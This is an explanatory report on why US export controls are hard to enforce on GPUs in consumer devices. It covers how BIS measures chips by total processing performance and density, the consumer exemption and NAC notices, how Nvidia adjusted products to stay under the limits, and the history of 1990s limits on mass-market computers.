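# Why export controls are hard to enforce on GPUs in consumer devices

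## What are export controls, and which consumer devices contain chips they could cover?

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep those chips out of China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. Companies first built GPUs to draw video game graphics, and they still sell millions for that purpose in graphics cards, laptops and games consoles. Phones contain smaller chips of a similar kind. A government that wants to deny a rival the computing power for AI therefore has to decide how to treat the chips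 in ordinary consumer devices.

### How an export control works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for commercial goods. It keeps a list of controlled items with a technical description of each. Advanced computing chips are listed under entry 3A090. An exporter first checks whether its product matches an entry. Whether it then needs a licence depends on where the product is going, who will have it and what they will do with it.

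The destination is the country where the goods will finally stay, which may not be the country they are first shipped to. The end user is the person or organisation that will finally hold them. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions, and a seller may need a licence to supply them with goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. The end use is the buyer's purpose for the goods. An ordinary component can need a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer will put it in a missile or, since 2022, in certain Chinese supercomputers.

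BIS can grant a licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. It also writes licence exceptions, which let exporters ship a class of goods without individual licences if they meet set terms.

These duties continue after the first sale. Suppose a distributor in Malaysia lawfully buys controlled American chips and then resells them to a company in China. US law treats the resale as a re-export, so the distributor needs the same permission as a seller shipping from California. A transfer between two companies in the same foreign country can also require permission. Officials use the term "diversion" for cases where a buyer lawfully acquires goods and then sells them to a forbidden customer.

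US rules also cover many goods that never enter the United States. Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, designs its GPUs in California, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the advanced ones. BIS claims authority over such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which can apply US law to a foreign-made product if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory came from such technology. Nearly every advanced chip meets that test, because chip designers use American design software and chip factories use American machines. A separate rule covers foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25% but less for some goods and countries. US law may therefore apply at every step when a Taiwanese factory makes a chip, a factory in a third country mounts it on a graphics card,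 and a trader in a fourth sells the card.

American officials can have legal authority over a sale without being able to stop it. They have strong leverage over Nvidia or TSMC, which could face large fines or lose access to American customers and machines, but much less over a small reseller abroad with a few boxes of graphics cards and no American assets.

### Why governments chose chips

Progress in AI depends on better algorithms, data and compute, the amount of calculation available. Algorithms and data are information, which people can copy across a border in seconds. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists the ease of copying AI software among the reasons AI is hard to govern. Chips, which provide compute, are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, pack and move through customs.

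The developers of advanced AI also need chips in quantity. They use compute to train a model on data and then to run the finished model, which is called inference. According to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advanced models typically need thousands of specialised chips, and developers train the leading ones on tens of thousands. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a survey of Nvidia's hardware, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months. At that rate, a buyer who can get only a few chips, or only old ones, quickly falls behind.

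There are also few suppliers. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, covers five designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together they account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Four are American, so the US government can restrict most of the supply by giving orders to a few domestic companies. Huawei is Chinese, and its chips limit what the policy can achieve.

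This argument applies only partly to consumer chips. The design of gaming GPUs is, if anything, more concentrated than that of AI chips. Nvidia had 92% of shipments of separate graphics cards in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market*. The US government can therefore tell the maker what to sell and to whom. But the cards then pass through distributors and shops to tens of millions of private owners, none of whom needs thousands of chips or has any reason to explain a purchase.

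### Why a games chip can run AI

A video game describes a scene as points in space, usually the corners of small triangles. To turn or move an object, the computer multiplies the coordinates of each point by a matrix, a small grid of numbers. A detailed scene has a vast number of points and pixels, and the result for one rarely depends on the result for another, so a chip with thousands of simple processors can work on many of them at once.

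The same arithmetic does most of the work in a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI. A basic layer of such a network takes a list of input numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a large matrix of weights, *W*, which training has set. Each output is a sum of products:

*y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

One pass through a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes about 16.8 million multiplications and as many additions. The outputs don't depend on each other, so a GPU can again divide the work among its cores. An ordinary central processor has far fewer cores.

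Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how Nvidia then changed its chips in ways that increasingly suited AI. In 2006 the company replaced the separate circuits for each stage of drawing with uniform processors that could do a wider range of work. In 2016 it added hardware for 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the previously standard 32-bit numbers and allow faster calculation. A year later it added tensor cores, small units dedicated to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, doing all 64 multiplications in one cycle of the chip's clock. Nvidia has put tensor cores into gaming cards since 2018. Games use them to sharpen images, but a buyer can also use them to run a language model.

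Gaming cards and data-centre GPUs differ more in their memory and connections than in these circuits. Since 2016 Nvidia has equipped its data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which is expensive but supplies data to the chip very fast, while desktop cards have continued to use a cheaper, slower type. The best data-centre GPUs also have fast direct links to one another, so that many can work on one task. These differences matter a great deal for training a large model on many chips at once, but less for running a small model on one card.

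However, IAPS found that high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered about three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Those ratios imply that a high-end consumer GPU had at most about 30 to 60% of a data-centre GPU's theoretical performance. The comparison predates the newest chips of both kinds, but it shows why a buyer who cannot get data-centre GPUs might consider consumer ones.

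### Which devices contain such chips

An accelerator is any chip, or part of a chip, built to do many calculations in parallel. The term covers GPUs and the specialised AI circuits in phones. Most modern consumer computers contain at least one.

Among consumer devices, a separate graphics card comes closest to data-centre hardware. It is a circuit board with its own GPU, memory and cooling, and it plugs into a desktop PC. The owner can remove it, post it to someone else, or install several in one machine. Gaming laptops also have a separate GPU, but the manufacturer solders it in place and limits its speed to reduce heat. Most other laptops and many desktops have no separate GPU. Their graphics circuits share a chip and a pool of memory with the central processor. In recent computers, that chip also has a neural processing unit, which runs small AI models using little power.

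Games consoles use a similar combined design with a much more powerful GPU. In the PlayStation 5, a single AMD chip holds the processor and GPU, and Nintendo's Switch 2 has an Nvidia chip with tensor cores. Console makers lock their machines to approved software, which makes them awkward to use for AI work even when the chip is capable of it. Phones have the smallest accelerators. Their main chip includes a GPU and a neural unit, which handle tasks such as improving photographs and recognising speech. Battery life and heat limit their performance.

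### How many there are

The market research firm IDC (2026) counted 1.26 billion smartphones shipped in 2025. The market has shrunk since then, largely because AI data centres have bought so much memory that phone and PC makers face a shortage. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) gives IDC's latest forecasts as 1.09 billion phones and 255 million PCs for 2026, and 953 million phones and 227 million PCs for 2027. On these figures, makers would ship more than three billion phones from 2025 through 2027.

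Graphics cards are a much smaller market. Peddie, in *Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, put shipments at 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026. His firm's estimates for the previous three quarters, reported by TechSpot and PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026), bring the total for the four quarters to about 48 million. These figures give only a rough idea of the market's size. PC Gamer doubts the quality of the data and notes that cards shipped to distributors may not have been sold yet. The 10% rise in Peddie's headline also does not match his quarterly totals, which show a rise of about 6%.

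The number of devices already in use is larger than any year's sales. Peddie expects 193 million separate graphics cards to be in use by 2030. Peddie's *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* forecasts three billion PC GPUs of all kinds in use by 2029. The number of computers will be lower, since a laptop can have both a built-in and a separate GPU. In the first quarter of 2026, PC makers took 70.3 million GPUs but only 57.6 million central processors. Among consoles, Gematsu's *PS5 shipments top 97.9 million, Marvel’s Wolverine tops 2.4 million* (2026) reports that more than 97.9 million PlayStation 5s have shipped, based on Sony's results to the end of September 2026.

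The number of data-centre chips is a poor measure of computing power, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI therefore converts its estimates into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia GPU that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips count for less than one each. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a partial estimate that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100 GPUs in the first quarter of 2022, equal to some 47,000 H100-equivalents.

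Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents for data centres by the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation, assuming a chip takes a quarter of a year to go into service. The individual estimates behind such totals are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Phone makers shipped about 63 phones in 2025 alone for each H100-equivalent that designers had sold for data centres by then.

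That ratio compares the number of units an inspector would have to handle, not their computing power. A phone or a mid-range graphics card has far less computing power than an H100. Epoch AI's Nvidia figures exclude gaming GPUs, so they don't provide a comparable total for consumer devices.

### Two meanings of "hard to enforce"

Calling controls on consumer chips hard to enforce can mean two things. It can mean that people evade an existing rule by smuggling goods through third countries or lying about who will use them. It can also mean that a government never wrote a rule because officials could not have policed it.

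Export controls cover the fastest consumer graphics cards, but some still reach China. IAPS wrote that high-end consumer GPUs needed a licence for China but could qualify for an exception because their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centres. It concluded that Chinese buyers probably had partial access through legal channels and some through illicit trade. It also cited news reports that Chinese workshops were rebuilding gaming cards for data centres and that resellers were stockpiling them. Investigators can trace this trade through court cases, customs seizures and street prices.

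Export controls allow companies to sell most phones, consoles and PCs in China, except to particular buyers or for particular uses, so there is no smuggling to measure. The size of the Chinese phone market suggests how much a broader rule would have to cover. Jiemian's *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot* (2026) gives IDC's figure of 285 million phones shipped in 2025, or about 780,000 a day. Apple shipped 46.2 million of them, and four Chinese companies, Huawei, vivo, Xiaomi and OPPO, shipped about 180 million. A US control would have to cover the chips that foreign suppliers sell to Chinese phone makers as well as finished American phones, and it could do little about chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make.

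The two cases call for different remedies. More inspectors and better sales records can slow a leak, but they do not affect a phone that anyone may lawfully ship. The evidence for the unwritten rule is also weaker. Officials may have left phones uncontrolled because they could not police them, because one phone adds almost nothing to an AI project, or because American companies would lose a large market. The legal speed limits, which ordinary phone chips do not approach, are consistent with all of these explanations. Older controls on mass-market computers are more informative, because officials then had to judge a product's controllability, or how far a government could in practice keep it from the people it wanted to deny.

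## Where does US law draw the line between a consumer chip and a controlled one?

US law sorts chips by their speed and by the market their maker intended them for. A data-centre chip can need a licence at a third of the speed that brings a gaming chip under the rules. Nearly all consumer devices therefore fall outside the controls. The exceptions are the fastest graphics cards, and even those can be exported to China without a full licence if BIS doesn't object.

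The tests for whether a chip is controlled are in entry 3A090 of the US control list. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to an earlier rule, gives the full entry as of February 2025.

### How the law measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. An exporter takes the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can do each second, in trillions, and doubles it, because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The exporter then multiplies by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied:

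TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

Data sheets usually include the doubling already, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

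The speed must be the chip's theoretical maximum, excluding any gain from skipping multiplications by zero. Many recent chips can skip some of these, and their makers often advertise the faster rate. Nvidia, for example, advertises its top gaming card, the RTX 5090, at 3,352 trillion operations a second, a figure for 4-bit numbers that assumes the chip skips half the work. Halving it gives 1,676, and multiplying by four, the number of bits, gives a TPP of about 6,700.

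An exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on a chip. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that analysed more than 100 chips against the rules, the sum covers everything on one circuit board, so a maker cannot avoid the controls by mounting two slower chips on a single card. A computer, however, is controlled if any one of its chips meets the limit. On that wording, a PC with four separate graphics cards, each below the limit, is not controlled.

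The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic parts made with the three-dimensional transistors found in modern chips, and excludes separate stacks of memory. CSET describes density as a rough guide to how advanced a chip is, since a newer chip usually needs less area and less electricity to reach the same TPP.

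### The limits and the consumer exemption

The two measures combine with a third test, which is whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for use in data centres. For a sale to China, the entry works out as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence | Licence exception NAC |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full licence | Not controlled |
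| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Licence exception NAC | Not controlled |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Licence exception NAC | Not controlled |
| Any lower combination | | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Licence exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) lets an exporter ship after notifying BIS. A chip described as "not controlled" is outside 3A090 but still subject to the rules on end users and end uses.

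The last column contains the consumer exemption. A note to 3A090 exempts any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not designed or marketed for data centres, regardless of its density. The exemption extends to the finished product, so containing an exempt chip does not make a laptop or console a controlled computer.

CSET suggests why BIS wrote the entry this way. Officials probably wanted to lower the speed limit to 1,600 because a Chinese company could buy many slower data-centre chips and train a large model on them. But that limit alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. The density test lets many of the old data-centre chips through, and the marketing test does the same for gaming chips.

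### What counts as "designed or marketed"

CSET names two kinds of evidence that BIS and company lawyers consider. The first is physical features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for very fast connections. The second is what the designer tells the public in press releases and data sheets. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) fits this account, stating that an exporter who gives notice under NAC must supply a data sheet or similar document showing whether the maker designed and marketed the item for data centres or for consumers.

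Both kinds of evidence concern the maker's choices, not what happens to the chip afterwards. If a Chinese workshop buys exempt gaming cards and installs them in a server hall, it has not changed how Nvidia designed or advertised them. Other rules may forbid that use, but BIS would have to learn about it before enforcing them.

Under a January 2025 BIS rule, a chip factory such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip above the limits unless it has specific evidence to the contrary. A statement of the chip's TPP and density from a BIS-approved designer is enough. So is confirmation from the factory or an approved packaging company that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor threshold rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The presumption makes it harder for a Chinese designer to pass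 off an AI chip as a gaming chip, but it binds only the factories and the companies that package chips for them, not the shops and traders who handle finished cards.

### Where real products fall

BIS has declined to publish a list of chips that qualify for NAC, because it also considers the buyer, the use and the quantity. The scores below are therefore calculated from the speeds that chipmakers advertise.

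| Product | Approximate TPP | Sold as a consumer product | If sold for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,700 | Notice under NAC | Full licence |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5,285 | Notice under NAC | Full licence |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | Not controlled by 3A090 | Full licence |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 3,600 | Not controlled by 3A090 | Full licence |
| Sony PlayStation 5 | 330 | Not controlled by 3A090 | Not controlled by 3A090 |

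The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card from 2022 until early 2025, does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 5,285, about 10% over the consumer limit of 4,800. The RTX 5080, one step below the RTX 5090 in the current range, falls well short of that limit. But its chip measures only about 378 square millimetres, so its density is about 9.5, far above the 5.92 threshold. The consumer exemption keeps it out of the controls. If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres, it would need a full licence to ship it to China.

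Consoles vary more than the table shows. Sony rates the standard PlayStation 5 at 10.3 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 330. It rates the PlayStation 5 Pro at 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If that figure excludes any gain from skipping zeros, the Pro's TPP is 2,400, which is half the consumer limit and well above the lowest limit for data-centre chips.

Phone chips are much further below the TPP threshold of 4,800. Apple advertised 35 trillion operations a second for the neural unit in its iPhone 15 Pro. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 280. The phone's GPU adds to the score, but the total is still a small fraction of the threshold. No plausible reading of "designed or marketed" would bring such a chip under 3A090.

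### Did the United States ban the RTX 4090?

The present limits, which BIS introduced in October 2023, are milder than some press coverage suggested, because NAC lets an exporter ship the RTX 4090 to China without a licence unless BIS objects. Some of the press reported that BIS had banned the card from China. PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* called the change an export ban in its headline, but went on to explain that Nvidia's filing to investors described "additional licensing requirements" and that companies could still apply for licences.

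The exporter files a notice with the chip's model, TPP and density, every party to the sale, the quantity, the value and the expected use, then waits up to 25 days. If BIS raises no concern in that time, its system issues a confirmation number and the exporter can ship the goods. CSET calls this an "expedited license". BIS has stated that it will demand a regular licence application if a notice raises national security concerns, and it normally presumes that it should deny applications for China. CSET therefore goes too far when it writes that chips outside the data-centre category never need a regular licence.

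The procedure also suits retailers badly. A notice may name only one end user and one final recipient, and no distributor may be a party to it. Approval covers only the exporter who applied, so a second exporter of the same card must file its own notice. The sale must also be based on a written purchase order, with a narrow exception, according to *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. A university that wants 20 cards could meet these terms, but they would rule out a wholesaler that wants 20,000 to sell to gamers it has never met. The law therefore does not ban these exports, though in practice it comes close to banning ordinary retail sales.

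The terms are looser outside China and for cards already in China. An exporter can send an RTX 4090 to most countries under the exception without telling BIS. CSET read the October 2023 rule as allowing this even if the buyer was a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, such as ByteDance's British arm. BIS's December 2023 answers suggest otherwise, since they require notice for buyers with a Chinese parent "wherever located". Transfers within China need no notice. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) moved the sales and transfers that need no notice into a separate exception, called ACA. A card's first buyer in China must therefore be named on a form, but that buyer can resell the card there without notice unless another rule bars the new owner from having it.

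### How the line moved, and how makers followed it

The US government imposed the first restrictions by letter, telling Nvidia on 26 August 2022 to stop exporting its A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs to China, according to a timeline by the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus. BIS's published rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed in October. Its stated aim was to limit China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons, other military work, intelligence and surveillance.

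That first version of 3A090 had no consumer exemption and hardly needed one. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that it controlled a chip only if the chip had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month, met the first condition but not the second, because it lacks the fast links of a data-centre GPU.

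Nvidia used the same gap for its data-centre products. It slowed the connections on the A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The chips were otherwise almost identical, except that the H800 was also slower at the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. BIS concluded that they were nearly as good for training AI models. In October 2023 it replaced the connection test with the limits on TPP and density, and created NAC in the same rule (BIS, 2023). Del Sozzo and colleagues present these limits as part of a January 2025 regulation, but CSET's account shows that they were already in place in 2023.

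The RTX 4090 came under control when the US dropped the connection test, although Nvidia had not changed the card. Nvidia then made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about a tenth of the processing cores disabled. By the same calculation as before, its TPP is about 4,700. In the next generation, the RTX 5090 D has as many general-purpose cores as the RTX 5090, but its advertised speed for AI calculations is 29% lower, which puts its TPP at about 4,750. This change has little effect on gaming and leaves the card's AI speed just under the legal limit.

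The H20, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule, shows how the density test works. It does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is not controlled if its density is below 3.2. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 and disabled much of it, so the H20's density is only about 2.9.

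Chipmakers can design products to stay under a fixed numerical limit. Such a limit also helps enforcement, because an official can tell a card's status from its model number. But the limit restricts only what it measures. The H20 kept the very fast memory of the full-performance chips in its product line, and fast memory is especially useful for inference.

### The unpublished limit on memory

In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 for this reason. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* quotes Nvidia's statement that it would need a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read from its memory, and interconnect bandwidth is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The government also restricted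 AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308.

BIS did not put these limits into 3A090. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thought the agency had probably used "is informed" letters, which privately tell a company that certain sales now need a licence. A letter takes effect at once and reveals little to competitors. It binds only the company that receives it, so an independent trader with a stock of cards may have no way of knowing the limit.

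The letters complicate the position of gaming cards. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090 D in China with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has the same advertised AI speed but 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and a quarter less memory bandwidth, at about 1,340 gigabytes a second. Nothing in 3A090 required that change, and the RTX 5090 D's bandwidth was already far below the H20's, which is about 4,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia may have received a stricter limit that it did not disclose, or it may have left itself a margin of safety. Either way, the published entry no longer fully explains which consumer cards an American company will sell in China.

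The policy on the H20 soon changed. By July 2025, Nvidia was applying to resume sales, S&P Global reported. The company said the government had assured it that it would receive licences.

### What the January 2026 rule means for gaming cards

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much faster data-centre GPU, to approved customers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The rule kept the limits in 3A090 but changed how officials review licence applications. Until then, officials had by default refused to license such chips for China. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

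The RTX 5090 is well within both limits. Its TPP is about 42% of the H200's, and its memory bandwidth, roughly 1,800 gigabytes a second, is a little over a third of the H200's. The rule does not mention gaming cards, but its wording does not restrict it to data-centre chips, and it explicitly includes the type of memory found on graphics cards in the bandwidth total. On a plain reading, a company applying for a licence to send RTX 5090s to China could ask for the more favourable review.

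The conditions make this route unlikely to help ordinary buyers. The exporter must ship from the United States, after an independent American laboratory has tested samples from the shipment. Total exports of the product to China may not exceed half the amount American customers have received. The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders, describe the recipient's physical security and explain how the recipient will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A data centre operator can supply these details but a person buying one card for a home computer cannot, so a company buying thousands of gaming cards for AI could find the route easier to use than a shop that sells to gamers.

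Licences are also harder to get because factories in Asia make most graphics cards, and BIS still presumes that it should refuse a licence to ship from a third country to China. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, note that foreign-made chips would presumably incur a new 25% tariff when they entered the United States for testing. The tariff's technical limits are similar but not identical to those of the licensing rule, so it may not apply to every chip the rule covers. Flanagan and colleagues also cite reports that the Chinese government would refuse most imports of the H200, in which case the American concession would have little effect.

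The new rule does not amend the part of the regulations that contains NAC, so an exporter of RTX 5090s can still begin with a notice and needs a licence only if BIS objects. But that notice procedure excludes distributors, and the licensing policy was not written for gaming cards. A data-centre GPU more than twice as fast as the RTX 5090, meanwhile, now has a published route to bulk sales in China.

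### Ordinary processors above the limit

The entry also covers chips that BIS probably never meant to control. In a later study of more than 900 AI chip products, CSET found that some central processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software, exceeded the limits. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need at least a notice under NAC for export to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three processors from Tachyum, a smaller American designer, appeared to need a full licence.

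The examples listed in 3A090 include GPUs, neural processors and several other types of chip, but not central processors. A separate, much broader control that BIS updated at the same time does name central processors. CSET infers that BIS either did not mean to restrict them under 3A090 or did not expect them to become fast enough for some years. They became fast enough because designers had begun to add circuits for multiplying matrices, so that a server could run an AI model without a separate GPU.

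The measure itself is also ambiguous for central processors. Their makers rarely publish a figure for operations per second, so an exporter has to calculate one from the number of cores, the operations each core does per clock cycle and the clock speed. A processor with 64 cores that each do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle has a TPP of about 3,040 at a boosted speed of 2.9 billion cycles a second, which is above the limit of 2,400. At a basic speed of 1.9 billion, its TPP is about 1,990, which is below the limit. CSET found that BIS had not said which speed to use.

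These were server chips, and the consumer exemption covers a home computer's processor until its TPP reaches 4,800. But that figure is fixed, and CSET expected a growing share of processors to pass the limits as manufacturing improved. Gaming GPUs are closer to the threshold. A successor to the RTX 5080, the second-fastest card in its range, would need a notice to BIS before each sale to China if it were only a third faster.

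## Did earlier controls on mass-market computers work?

From the 1980s the United States controlled exports of computers that could calculate faster than a set limit. The policy worked while a handful of companies made supercomputers in small numbers. Once makers began to build fast machines from the same chips as office workstations, officials repeatedly raised the limit. By 2000 a buyer could exceed it by linking computers that needed no licence.

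### From supercomputers to personal computers

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed explicit approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged the Cold War controls on the fastest machines very effective. They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used one, though there may have been others that nobody detected.

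Export controls on computers first failed with the personal computer. By the 1980s manufacturers in many countries were making small, cheap machines by the million and selling them through many dealers. The Commerce Department gave up controlling the earliest models in January 1985, when it freed machines such as IBM's PC-XT for export. It kept its controls on supercomputers, for which Japan was the only serious rival supplier. The United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer sales, at first by keeping a list of about ten named machines.

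In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The MTOPS formula combined the maximum speeds of a computer's calculating units and adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled. Like the TPP score in today's chip rules, it measured what the hardware could do in theory, not how well it ran a particular program.

### A test for a workable limit

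By 1995 the limit was 1,500 MTOPS, and computer makers wanted it higher. Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to set the limit. They argued that a control on computers makes sense only if some important military tasks require a very fast computer, hostile countries have the skill to carry out those tasks, and governments can in practice control the machines.

These conditions set a floor and a ceiling for the limit. The floor is the speed of the best computer that a hostile country can get anyway, either because it makes such machines itself or because nobody can control the foreign ones. Any lower limit burdens exporters without keeping those computers from the country. The ceiling is the lowest speed above the floor at which an important military task becomes possible, since a higher limit would let the country buy computers capable of that task.

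The researchers put the floor, below which computers could not be controlled, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They found that one group of military research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A workable limit could therefore be set between the floor and these tasks, but the gap was closing. They expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, enough for the least demanding research tasks, and to pass 16,000 before 2000, enough for the least demanding battlefield tasks too.

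To find the floor, they had to decide which computers a government could control. They named six features that matter:

| Feature | Effect on control |
|---|---|
| Size | The largest machines needed special power supplies, cooling and rooms. Owners could easily move a desktop or rack model. |
| Age | One maker said customers removed half its systems within four years. Resale markets were extensive two to three years after launch. |
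| Ease of upgrading | A buyer could order a small system below the limit and later add processors without the maker's help. |
| Number in use | Companies thought tracking became difficult at somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines. |
| Sales channels | Supercomputer makers sold directly to users. Workstation makers used dealers, so no single company followed a machine from factory to user. |
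| Price of the smallest version | Below about $500,000, many university and company departments could buy a system from their own budgets. |

The researchers treated controllability as a matter of degree that depended on more than one feature. Two of their examples from 1995 were large servers from Cray and Silicon Graphics. Both companies were confident they knew where nearly all the machines were, but owners could add processors so easily that neither company could know how fast each machine had become. The researchers estimated that such systems became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale, once enough were in use to support a second-hand market.

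### How the limit rose

The government adopted much of this reasoning in October 1995. It sorted countries into four tiers. For tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, it set one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers. The table's figures for 1991 and 1994 come from the agreement with Japan, and the later ones are the limits for tier 3. Most of the dates come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

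| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Why officials raised it again |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Ordinary workstations began to count as supercomputers |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Servers with several processors reached 4,000 to 5,000 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Faster processors spread to cheaper machines |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Industry forecast faster mass-market chips within months |
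| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Industry expected a four-processor computer of about 24,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Buyers could link small computers into faster systems |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Industry expected a 32-processor server of about 190,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | BIS changed the measure in 2006 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under 11 years, doubling about every 13 months. Most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Many home computers would have needed an export licence for China under the civilian limit that applied until 1999.

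In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and related technology, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance. It is the number of calculations a computer can do per second on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions, multiplied by a weight that depends on the type of processor. BIS adopted the measure in April 2006 with a limit of 0.75. The weights made the rule more lenient for mass-market technology. Ordinary processors have a weight of 0.3, so a computer built from them could do 2.5 trillion such calculations a second before it reached the limit. The specialised vector processors found in some supercomputers have a weight of 0.9, so a computer built from those reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion.

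### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the policy several times. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines. The limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, but government scientists and industry advisers had confirmed that people were linking readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that China and India had the expertise to build such clusters.

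A cluster with a score of 70,000 could not do everything that a single computer with that score could. The Los Alamos officials said clusters were harder to run than to build. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters were therefore good at jobs that divide into independent parts, such as analysing many images, and poor at jobs in which the processors must keep exchanging data, such as weather prediction, so Goodman and colleagues left them out when calculating the floor. GAO's figure shows that the limit no longer capped the total computing power a country could assemble, but it does not show that every military task had become possible.

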